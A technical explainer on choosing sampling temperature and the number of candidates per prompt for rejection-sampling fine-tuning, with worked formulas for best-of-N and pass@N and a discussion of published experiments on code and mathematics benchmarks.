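# Setting sampling temperature and candidate count for rejection-sampling fine-tuning data

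## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works and what the two settings control

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is a method for improving a language model with model-generated answers. Developers sample several answers, called candidates, for each of many prompts, rate them, discard the poor ones and train the model on the rest. The sampling temperature (T) controls how much the candidates for one prompt vary, and the candidate count (N) is the number of candidates per prompt.

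The name comes from statistics, as Lambert explains in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A statistician who cannot draw from a complicated distribution draws from a simpler one and keeps only the draws that pass a test. In RFT, the simpler distribution is the model's output and the complicated one is the distribution of good answers. The classical procedure accepts each draw with some probability. According to *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025), a line of reasoning in mathematics nearly always determines the final answer, so the acceptance probability is close to one or zero and the procedure amounts to keeping the correct candidates.

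### The procedure

Developers first choose M prompts. Reusing the prompts from an earlier stage of instruction training is simplest, though Lambert warns that it can cause some overfitting. They then draw N candidates for each prompt, which gives M × N in all, and run every candidate through a scorer. The scorer is whatever rates candidates for selection: a reward model, a language-model judge, or an automatic check such as unit tests. A selection rule picks the selected set S, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on S finishes the job. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, write the training objective as the sum of log-probabilities

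$$\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where x is a prompt, y a selected candidate and π_θ the model with parameters θ. Training raises this sum. Only the tokens of the candidate count towards it, and the prompt serves as context.

The scores do not appear in the objective, so every candidate in S has equal weight. Rejected candidates have no effect on the parameters. T and N can therefore influence the trained model only by changing which candidates end up in S. One cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning is a round, and the next round samples from the updated model.

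In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) gives the counts for each step of one run. He used the four-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-4B-Base and 100 counting problems, each with one integer as its answer. He drew 192 candidates per problem at T = 1.0, for a total of 19,200. A program compared each final integer with the known answer, and Chaudhry kept every correct candidate except exact duplicates. That left 7,961 candidates, from 95 of the 100 problems. He had classed 34 of the problems as hard because the model solved them at most once in eight tries, and these supplied only 595 of the kept candidates, or about 7% of the training data.

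The gains from rejection-sampling fine-tuning vary widely. In Chaudhry's experiment, a single round raised accuracy from 67.3% to 69.6% when the model always took its most likely next token. Accuracy on sampled answers rose more, from 42.5% to between 51% and 54% across his three prompt sets, but a control that rewarded only the answer format raised it to 60.3%, so formatting may explain that gain. Xiong and colleagues kept resampling from the current model and report a much larger improvement, from 23.6% to 52.3%, in a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks.

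### Scorers and gold labels

Mathematics and programming are convenient for RFT because they have gold labels, which are trusted verdicts on a candidate, such as a known correct answer or a careful human judgment. In programming, unit tests usually provide these labels. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe for coding agents, in which each candidate is a whole run of commands and edits. Developers drop every run whose final patch fails the tests. The paper criticizes this recipe for discarding partly correct work, which makes up a large part of the samples on hard tasks.

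With gold labels, one can also measure how often sampling succeeds, usually with pass@N, the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each candidate is independently correct with probability p, then pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that the Codex model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With ten candidates, success is practically certain on the first problem, 84% likely on the second and 5% likely on the third.

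Estimating pass@N takes some care. Chen and colleagues draw n candidates, with n at least as large as N, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N},$$

the share of all N-candidate subsets that contain a correct one. Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula gives a biased figure. With one correct candidate in four and N = 2, for instance, it gives 44% where the subset count gives 50%.

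Open-ended tasks, such as giving advice or writing an essay, have no answer key. Developers can collect careful human judgments on a few candidates, but RFT needs thousands, so they rely on a model to score them. The common choice is a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. It is trained on pairs of answers in which a person (or another model) preferred one to the other. In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert explains the underlying assumption that the probability that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is σ(r_i − r_j), where r_i and r_j are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers can instead prompt a language model to act as judge, which is easier to set up, but Lambert notes that such judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks built for reward models.

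A learned scorer can be wrong, and picking the highest-scoring of many candidates also favors those whose scores are mistakenly high. An answer key is less prone to this problem, although a check on the final number will pass a candidate that reached it by bad reasoning.

### Two selection rules

Lambert illustrates selection with five prompts and four candidates each. The entries are scores.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
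|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Best per prompt takes the highest score in each row (0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6). Best overall takes the K highest scores in the table, regardless of row. With K = 5, it replaces the 0.6 from prompt 5 with the 0.7 from candidate 4 of prompt 3. The mean score of the selected set rises from 0.76 to 0.78, but prompt 5 is left out of training. Lambert remarks that best overall can favour easy prompts in this way.

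Best overall has a further problem when the scorer is a reward model. The model's training loss depends only on the difference r_i − r_j between the scores of two answers, normally to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt would leave the fit unchanged. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer scoring 0.7 on prompt 3 is better than one scoring 0.6 on prompt 5.

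A pass-or-fail check leaves many candidates tied, and researchers choose among them differently. Chaudhry kept all correct candidates. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) draws five candidates per question, keeps one correct answer at random, and skips the question for that round if there is none. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes a run with N = 8 that kept the first candidate to pass, which yielded 1,940 training examples from 6,000 prompts (32% coverage). *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tried several recipes, including keeping every eligible candidate and keeping only the one its verifier rated best. These recipes are hard to rank because the results are noisy. Keeping every eligible candidate scored 60.1% on the easier problems with one random seed and 55.7% with another.

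The effect of increasing N, the number of candidates per prompt, depends on the selection rule. If developers keep only the best candidate for each of the M prompts, the selected set always has M members, and a larger N only makes the selection stricter. If they keep every correct candidate, the set grows with N, and it grows fastest on the prompts that the model already answers correctly most often.

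### Temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns every token i in its vocabulary a number u_i, the logit. Sampling software divides the logits by T and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) give in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}.$$

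Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| B | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 14.8% |

Temperature changes how likely the tokens are relative to each other, but not their order. A is 55 times as likely as C at T = 0.5 and about four times as likely at T = 1.5. As T approaches zero, the model picks A every time, which is greedy decoding, so drawing N candidates yields N copies of one answer.

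Small differences per token add up over a long answer. Suppose C is an error that ruins the answer and the same choice comes up 20 times. The chance of never drawing C is 73% at T = 0.5, 15% at T = 1 and 4% at T = 1.5. Real models often give the most likely token a much higher probability than this toy example does. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence explaining that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. The word "light" has a probability of 98.3% at T = 1. At T = 3 it has 34.4%, and most of the remainder is spread over thousands of tokens that make little sense there.

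Truncation rules cut off that tail before sampling. Top-p keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's.

Most sampling software applies the temperature before truncating, so truncation acts on probabilities that T has already flattened. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that raising T from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens kept by top-p with p = 0.9 from 2 to about 90,000, while the median for min-p with a fraction of 0.1 rose from 1 to 14. A high temperature is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the truncation rule used with it. At T = 1 the rule hardly mattered in their tests, where coding agents resolved between 33% and 37% of a set of 100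 software issues under every rule compared.

### Sampling from the model itself or from a teacher

In most of the recipes above, the model trains on candidates it wrote itself. This keeps the training data close to what the model would write anyway, which *RIFT* (2026) names as an advantage of the method. It also means that a prompt the model never answers correctly contributes no training data, however useful it would have been.

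The alternative is to sample from a stronger teacher and train a smaller student on the selected answers. The selection and the loss stay the same, but T now applies to the teacher's logits, and the student may have to learn text it would rarely have produced. The reranking experiment used both arrangements, training first on a teacher's answers and then on the model's own accepted ones with the same objective. Experiments on T and N come from both arrangements, and a good value in one may not suit the other. The same T gives a different spread of answers in models with different logits, and a teacher that solves most prompts on the first attempt needs few candidates to cover them.

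### The usual ranges and the trade-off

Lambert says the usual temperature is 0.7 to 1.0, because selection needs candidates that differ. He puts the usual candidate count at 10 to 30 or more, because selection is noisy with too few. Both ranges are rules of thumb. He calls RFT "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning, and he knows of no fully open reproduction of the version that uses a reward model. He suspects that training the reward model involves some subtle tricks.

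Recent recipes with automatic checks do not closely follow the range for N. Xiong and colleagues drew four candidates per prompt in each iteration, the experiments already described used five and eight, and Chaudhry used 192. Lambert's reason for a minimum applies less to these recipes, because a reliable check does not become noisier when there are few candidates. However, a small N reduces their coverage of hard prompts.

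Both settings involve the same trade-off, in which more variation among candidates makes an excellent one more likely but lowers their average quality. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a Codex model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for the best of 100. Average quality can fall sharply as temperature rises. Nguyen and colleagues sampled single answers to grade-school mathematics problems from Mistral 7B, an older open model, without truncation, and found that 29.6% were correct at T = 0.7, 17.5% at T = 1.0 and none at T = 1.5.

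How much of that loss is acceptable depends on N, the number of candidates per prompt. With one candidate, only average quality matters, so variation only hurts. With many candidates, a good scorer removes the poor ones from the data, so they only waste computing time. *CarBoN* (2025) reports results for temperatures from T = 0.1 to 1.6 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics. The software selected an answer from N candidates, with no training afterward. Extra candidates added almost nothing at the lowest temperatures, and accuracy fell sharply at T = 1.6 with every selection method.

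## How temperature changes the best candidate in a pool

When developers keep only the best candidate for each prompt, a higher temperature helps if the wider spread of scores makes up for the lower average. A short formula gives a first estimate of the number of candidates per prompt, N, at which that happens.

### The expected score of the best candidate

Suppose that the scores of one prompt's candidates at temperature T follow a normal distribution with mean m(T) and standard deviation s(T). Each score then equals m(T) + s(T)·Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidate with the largest Z also has the largest score, so the best of N candidates scores m(T) + s(T)·max(Z₁, …, Z_N). Averaging over many pools gives

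$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }N]=m(T)+s(T)\,c_N .$$

The expected-best factor c_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. It depends on N alone:

$$c_N=N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz .$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. The integrand covers the case where one draw lands at z and the other N − 1 fall below it. The factor N accounts for the fact that any of the draws could be the highest.

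| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_N | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.51 |

The factor grows slowly. Going from one candidate to four adds 1.03 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.57.

Here is an invented example with three temperatures. The scores are in arbitrary units, and the last four columns give the expected score of the best candidate.

| T | Mean | Standard deviation | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
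|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | **0** | 0.62 | 1.06 | 1.51 |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | −0.20 | **0.73** | **1.39** | 2.06 |
| 1.3 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.90 | 0.34 | 1.22 | **2.11** |

The best temperature is 0.7 for a single candidate, 1.0 for 16 and 1.3 for 100. In general, a higher temperature T₂ beats a lower temperature T₁ once

$$c_N>\frac{m(T_1)-m(T_2)}{s(T_2)-s(T_1)},$$

which is the loss in mean divided by the gain in spread. Moving from 0.7 to 1.0 costs 0.2 and gains 0.3, so it pays from N = 3. Moving from 1.0 to 1.3 costs 0.7 for the same gain in spread and pays only when N is just over 60. Even at N = 100 the advantage of T = 1.3 is a mere 0.05, so a developer who settled on 1.0 would lose very little.

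Developers using the formula should measure s(T) within each prompt and then average over prompts. The standard deviation of scores across all prompts also includes differences between easy and hard prompts, which don't help when picking the best candidate for each prompt.

### A noisy scorer lowers the best temperature

So far the score has stood for quality. A reward model's scores are only correlated with quality, and the candidate that wins on score is often not the best one. Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ. A candidate that scores z standard deviations above the mean is then, on average, ρz standard deviations above the mean in quality. The winner's score is c_N standard deviations above the mean on average, so its expected quality is

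$$m(T)+\rho\,s(T)\,c_N ,$$

where m and s now describe quality.

With ρ = 0.5, selection adds half as much quality as before, but the loss in average quality at high temperature stays the same. In the invented example at N = 100, the expected quality of the selected candidate is 0.75 at T = 0.7, 0.93 at T = 1.0 and 0.61 at T = 1.3. T = 1.3, which was best with a perfect scorer, is now the worst of the three. The c_N threshold for moving from T = 1.0 to T = 1.3 doubles to 4.67, which requires several hundred thousand candidates.

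This result assumes that ρ is the same at every temperature, which may not be true. If the scorer instead adds an error with a fixed standard deviation σ to the true quality, then ρ = s/√(s² + σ²). In that case ρ rises with the spread s, because larger differences in quality are easier to detect despite the noise. With σ = 1.56, ρ is 0.36 at T = 0.7, 0.5 at T = 1.0 and 0.61 at T = 1.3. At N = 100, temperatures 1.0 and 1.3 now give nearly equal results, 0.93 and 0.94. However, a reward model may make larger errors on the odd text that a high temperature produces, which would work against this rise in ρ. Scorer noise always reduces the benefit of selection, but measuring how far it lowers the best temperature requires comparing scores with gold labels at each temperature under consideration.

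Some scorers are barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues sampled programs from the 12-billion-parameter Codex model at T = 0.8 and chose among them using the model's own token probabilities, without running any tests. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token beat a random choice, but choosing by the sum of the log-probabilities could be slightly worse than random. When a scorer does no better than random, ρ is zero or negative, and a larger or more varied pool cannot help.

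### Where the normal assumption fails

The formula fails most clearly on pass-or-fail scores. If half of all candidates are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the formula gives a best-of-16 score of 1.38, even though the maximum is 1. The right quantity for these scores is pass@N, which levels off at 1. Grades from 1 to 10 cause a milder version of the problem, because once most pools contain a 10, extra spread can't raise their best grade.

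Skewed scores are harder to notice. At high temperatures some candidates turn into gibberish, which lowers the mean and greatly increases the standard deviation without improving the best candidates. In an invented example, scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, and a fifth of the candidates are then replaced with junk that scores −3. The mean falls to −0.6 and the standard deviation rises to 1.31, so the formula gives 1.72 for the best of 16. But only about 13 candidates are usable, and the best of them scores about 1.0, slightly less than the 1.06 without junk. A developer who relied on the formula would set the temperature too high.

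Large pools also depend on the extreme upper tail, where a normal curve may fit badly even if it fits the middle well. A safer method is to draw n candidates at each temperature, with n larger than N, and average the best score over all subsets of size N. If x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ are the sorted scores, that average is

$$\sum_{i=N}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{n}{N}}\,x_{(i)} .$$

The fraction is the probability that the i-th lowest score is the highest in a random subset. This method counts subsets, as the pass@N estimator does, and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Where gold labels exist, replacing x₍ᵢ₎ with the true quality of the i-th candidate, still sorted by score, also accounts for scorer noise.

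### Early results from code generation

Most measurements of how the best temperature changes with N come from tasks with automatic checks, and they report pass@N. Chen and colleagues set this pattern in the 2021 Codex paper. They plotted pass@N against N at several temperatures and found that higher temperatures did better when N was large, probably because the programs were more diverse. They concluded that one must tune the temperature for each N. When they compared models of different sizes, they used the temperatures that worked best for their 679-million-parameter model, which were 0.2 at N = 1 and 0.8 at N = 100.

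The settings that work best for one attempt can do very poorly over many. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) varied the prompt wording and temperature for Codex. The combination that was best at pass@1 fell 16.1 points short of the best combination at pass@10 and 42.7 points short at pass@100. The best wording changed along with the temperature, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to temperature alone.

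The Codex values do not carry over to other models. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), a temperature of 0.8 already reduced pass@100 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The paper suggests that a good enough model loses more correctness than it gains in variety at such a temperature.

The upward shift seems robust, appearing even in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) tested one, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, on a standard set of programming problems. The model's pass@1 was never higher than the 45.7% it reached at the lowest temperature. Its pass@5 peaked at 59.6% at a higher temperature, where pass@1 had fallen to 40.2%.

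### Success curves for individual questions

The most detailed measurements come from Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, mathematics problems from MATH-500, and multiple-choice questions from Hi-ToM about what characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, and often about 10,000 for the harder programming problems. They checked programs with unit tests, mathematics solutions by their final answers, and multiple-choice responses by the option chosen.

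This gave them a curve for every question, showing the probability of a correct answer at each temperature. Nearly all the curves had one of two shapes. Some started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. The others started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then fell. The curves started at 1 or 0 because decoding at T = 0 is greedy and always gives the same answer, which is either right or wrong. Many of the easier questions in the second group peaked at a temperature just above 0, where a little randomness was enough to get the model away from a wrong greedy answer.

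The evidence for a single peak is somewhat weaker than the smooth curves suggest, because the fitting procedure allows only one. However, Orly and colleagues report that very few questions deviated from the pattern in the raw data, and that most of those deviations could have been due to chance.

The hardness H of a question is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of at least one success at the question's best temperature. If p is the success rate at that temperature, H = −1/ln(1 − p), so a question with p = 1% has a hardness of about 100. Harder questions mostly have higher best temperatures. On MATH-500, excluding questions whose best temperature is near zero, the average best temperature rose from 0.74 among the easiest questions to 0.90 among the hardest for GPT-OSS, from 0.49 to 0.70 for Mistral, and from 0.61 to 0.85 for Qwen3-0.6B, but fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.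 On LiveCodeBench the rise was gentle for all four models, and on Hi-ToM it was steep.

The best single temperature for the whole set of questions also tends to rise with N:

| Benchmark | Model | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 256 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
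| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hi-ToM | GPT-OSS 20B | 1.125 | 1.275 | 1.5 | 1.575 |
| | Mistral 7B | 1.425 | 1.575 | 1.8 | 1.875 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.575 |

The best temperature is no higher at N = 1,024 than at N = 1 in two of the twelve rows. Both are on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-OSS and Qwen3-0.6B do better on single attempts at a moderate temperature than at a very low one. For example, GPT-OSS solved 34.4% of the problems per attempt at T = 0.1 and 40.8% at T = 0.9. So a higher temperature doesn't always lower average quality, and when it improves quality at first, the trade-off in the formula begins only above the temperature where quality peaks.

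The very high values on Hi-ToM warrant some caution. Orly and colleagues kept only questions that the models had answered correctly less than 30% of the time in a first test, so these rows describe hard questions. Each question also has 15 options, so blind guessing would find the right one at least once in 16 attempts about two-thirds of the time. Part of the benefit of high temperatures may therefore come from more varied guessing. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a lucky guess would enter the training data together with its faulty reasoning.

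The pass rates show how much is at stake. These are for Mistral on LiveCodeBench:

| N | T = 0.3 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| 16 | 38.0% | 47.5% | 46.6% | 27.3% |
| 128 | 55.3% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 50.9% |
| 512 | 66.0% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 65.9% |

The percentages cover only the 359 of 975 problems that Mistral could solve at least once in a thousand attempts at some temperature, so its success rate on the full benchmark is lower. At every N above 1, results differ little between T = 0.8 and T = 1.0. Success rates are considerably lower far outside that range, and T = 0.3, the best setting for one attempt, leaves about a third of the problems unsolved after 512 attempts.

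### Why the budget matters more than the mix of questions

Orly and colleagues explain the rise with N through a short calculation. A question of hardness H has probability 1 − e^(−N/H) of yielding a correct answer within N attempts, and one more attempt adds about (1/H)·e^(−N/H). For a fixed N, this gain is largest when H = N. Much easier questions have almost certainly yielded a correct answer already, and much harder ones probably won't yield one even with another attempt. An extra attempt on a question ten times harder adds 25% as much as on a question with H = N, and an extra attempt on one ten times easier adds about 0.1% as much.

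Temperature therefore matters mainly for questions with a success rate close to 1/N, where N is the number of candidates. This is about 6% for 16 candidates and 0.4% for 256. The model mostly does best on questions near 0.4% at higher temperatures.

A developer can therefore tune the temperature on a set of prompts that doesn't closely match the real one, as long as N is the same. Orly and colleagues tested this by giving the questions random weights, choosing the best temperature for the weighted set and scoring it on the original one. They measured how uneven the weights were by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when all the weights are equal. The chosen temperature lowered the pass rate by less than a tenth in 99% of the reweightings with divergences between 1 and 2, and in about 90% of those with divergences above 3. Large losses were more common at small N. Under the most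 extreme weights for Mistral on LiveCodeBench, 70% of the choices stayed within a tenth of the best pass rate at N = 4, compared with 88% at N = 512.

All these results concern pass@N, and none of the models went through any training. If developers keep one correct candidate per prompt, pass@N is the right measure, because it gives the share of prompts with at least one correct candidate. If they keep every correct candidate, the expected number per prompt is N times the success rate per attempt, so the best temperature for a single attempt is also the best for any N. With 512 candidates from Mistral, T = 0.3 would give an average of 95 correct programs per problem and cover 66% of the problems, while T = 1.0 would give 73 and cover 89%. Pass rates can't show which set would train the better model.

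The study's graders were also close to perfect compared with a reward model. Meta's temperature curves for Llama 2 use reward-model scores, but they belong in the discussion of changes between training rounds. The calculation with ρ suggests that the best temperature for a learned scorer is probably no higher than the best temperature for pass@N.

### Mixing temperatures in one pool

If the best temperature differs between questions, drawing candidates at several temperatures seems natural. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) make the strongest case for this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They tested four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, drawing 1,024 answers per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. A question counted as solved if any answer was correct, and the models solved on average 7.3 percentage points more questions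 than with 1,024 answers at T = 0.6 alone.

The mixed pool was twelve times as large, so extra sampling could explain some of the gain. Wu and colleagues checked this with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, by increasing the number of answers at a single temperature from 1,024 to 13,312. A few more problems then had a correct final answer, but when GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning, these answers turned out to be guesses. Using several temperatures instead raised the share of solved problems by 6.67 percentage points, or two problems.

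Their evidence that some questions can be solved only at certain temperatures is weaker. In one example, the model solved a problem in two of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts would still fail about 14% of the time. With a dozen temperatures and many hard problems, such gaps will appear by chance.

Orly and colleagues compared mixed and single temperatures with equal budgets. They computed the best division of N attempts among the temperatures they had tested. For at least some values of N, this mix beat any fixed temperature by about 10%, but most of the advantage disappeared when they let the single temperature change with N. On LiveCodeBench, they chose both the mix and the single temperature using all questions but one, scored them on the remaining question, and repeated this for every question.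 The two differed by at most about one percentage point at any N up to 512, and the single temperature was sometimes ahead.

A simplified case shows why mixing temperatures gains so little. Suppose two questions peak at different temperatures, each with success rate P_E at its own peak and almost no chance at the other's. At a compromise temperature between the peaks, both have success rate P_C. Splitting N samples per question evenly between the two peak temperatures gives each question N/2 useful attempts at rate P_E, while the compromise temperature gives each N attempts at rate P_C. For small success rates, splitting is better only if P_E is more than twice P_C. With P_E = 4%, P_C = 3% and N = 32, the probability of solving each question is 62% at the compromise temperature and 48% with splitting. If P_C falls to 1.5%, the probability at the compromise temperature drops to 38%. When the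 success-rate curves are bell-shaped, so that each question has some chance at the other's peak, the threshold for P_E/P_C drops from 2 to about 1.65.

For most questions of similar difficulty, the temperatures that work well overlap more than that. Orly and colleagues marked the range of temperatures that gave at least half the peak success rate on each question, then looked for the temperature that lay in the most ranges. On MATH-500, that temperature lay in every range for the easiest questions, but in only 33% to 67% of the ranges for the hardest, depending on the model. Mixing temperatures can therefore help more on very hard questions, but the study excludes questions that the model did not solve at least once in a thousand attempts at any temperature. Wu and colleagues' gains come largely from problems near that limit, so the two findings are compatible.

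Dividing the sampling budget equally among many temperatures is a reasonable precaution when tuning is impractical. For Mistral on LiveCodeBench at N = 16, splitting the samples equally across temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0 solved 41.9% of the problems, compared with 47.5% at the best single temperature and 26.6% at T = 0.1. Some of those samples were drawn at temperatures where the model almost never succeeds, so a narrower range would probably have done better.

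Evidence from training is scarce. *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with best-of-N sampling to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to write web interfaces. Training with two candidates per prompt, one at T = 0.3 and one at T = 0.7, gave 41.5% accuracy, compared with 39.0% when both were at T = 0.3. Adding a third candidate at T = 0.45 raised accuracy only to 41.8%. Tsai and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but they did not test two candidates at T = 0.7, so the higher temperature alone may explain the gain.

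## How many candidates to draw for each prompt

Each additional candidate for a prompt adds less than the one before, and the computing time it uses could go to another prompt instead. A good candidate count N therefore depends on how quickly the added benefit shrinks and on what other prompts the developer has.

### How fast the returns fall

If a developer keeps only the top-scoring candidate for each prompt, the next candidate after N draws is the new best with probability 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 candidates is equally likely to have the highest score. This holds for any score distribution without ties. The ninth candidate beats the first eight 11% of the time, and the 65th beats the first 64 1.5% of the time.

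If scores are normal, the expected best score rises with c_N. Each doubling of N adds the following amount, in standard deviations:

| N | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 | 32 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in c_N | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The last doubling still adds about half as much as the first, but it takes 32 extra candidates instead of one.

With a pass-or-fail check, returns follow pass@N, or 1 − (1 − p)^N for a prompt with success rate p.

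| Success rate p | N = 8 | N = 64 | N = 256 | N needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 99% | 114 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 40% | 1,151 |

While N is far below 1/p, each extra candidate helps almost as much as the one before. On a prompt with p = 2%, going from 8 candidates to 16 nearly doubles the chance of at least one accepted candidate, from 15% to 28%. On one with p = 30%, the same increase adds less than six percentage points, so no single N suits both prompts.

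Drawing more candidates may bring diminishing returns even for developers who keep every correct one, since a fortieth correct answer to the same prompt probably improves the model less than the first.

### More prompts or more candidates

Suppose a developer can generate at most 64,000 candidates, and the model answers each available prompt correctly 2% of the time. The developer could draw 64 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts, or 8 for each of 8,000.

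| | 1,000 prompts, N = 64 | 8,000 prompts, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts with a correct candidate | 73% | 15% |
| Number of such prompts | about 725 | about 1,190 |
| Correct candidates in all | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | 2.34 | 1.42 |

Both plans produce the same number of correct candidates, but the plan with 8,000 prompts spreads them over about 65% more prompts. A developer who keeps one correct answer per prompt gets about 1,190 training examples instead of 725. As long as all prompts are equally hard, spreading the candidates over more prompts always yields more of these examples. Drawing a single candidate for each of 64,000 prompts would solve 1,280 of them.

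The last row applies when a reward model gives each candidate a continuous score and the developer keeps only the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt. The developer then chooses between 8,000 examples and a set of 1,000 that scores 0.92 standard deviations higher on average, but cannot calculate which set would train the better model.

The extra 7,000 prompts often do not exist, and writing a new problem with a trusted answer may cost far more than sampling 64 candidates. With only 1,000 prompts, drawing 64 candidates for each instead of 8 would raise the number solved from about 150 to about 725, so the additional draws are well worth it.

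The extra prompts may also be too easy. Suppose the model gets each of the additional 7,000 right 90% of the time. With eight draws per prompt, it would solve practically all of them, but only about 150 of the original 1,000. If the developer keeps every correct candidate, the easy prompts supply about 50,400 training examples and the hard ones 160, or 0.3% of the total. The same budget would cover 2 draws for each easy prompt and 50 for each hard one. The model would then solve 6,930 easy prompts and about 636 hard ones, which is 70 fewer easy prompts and nearly 490 more hard ones.

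### Drawing until a prompt has enough correct answers

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar imbalance in MetaMathQA, a popular set of sampled answers to mathematics problems. Part of MetaMathQA comes from MATH, a collection of competition problems that people graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. MetaMathQA's creators sampled equally for every problem and got no correct answer for 51.1% of the level 5 problems. Level 5 is the largest group in MATH, yet it supplied only 10.5% of the sampled answers.

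The remedy in the paper, difficulty-aware rejection tuning (DART), sets a target for the number of correct answers instead of the number of draws. One version, Uniform, keeps drawing until every prompt has the same number of correct answers, which was 40 in the experiments. The other, Prop2Diff, makes the target proportional to the prompt's fail rate, the share of sampled answers that are wrong. The hardest prompts get 192 correct answers, and every prompt gets at least one if the model can produce it.

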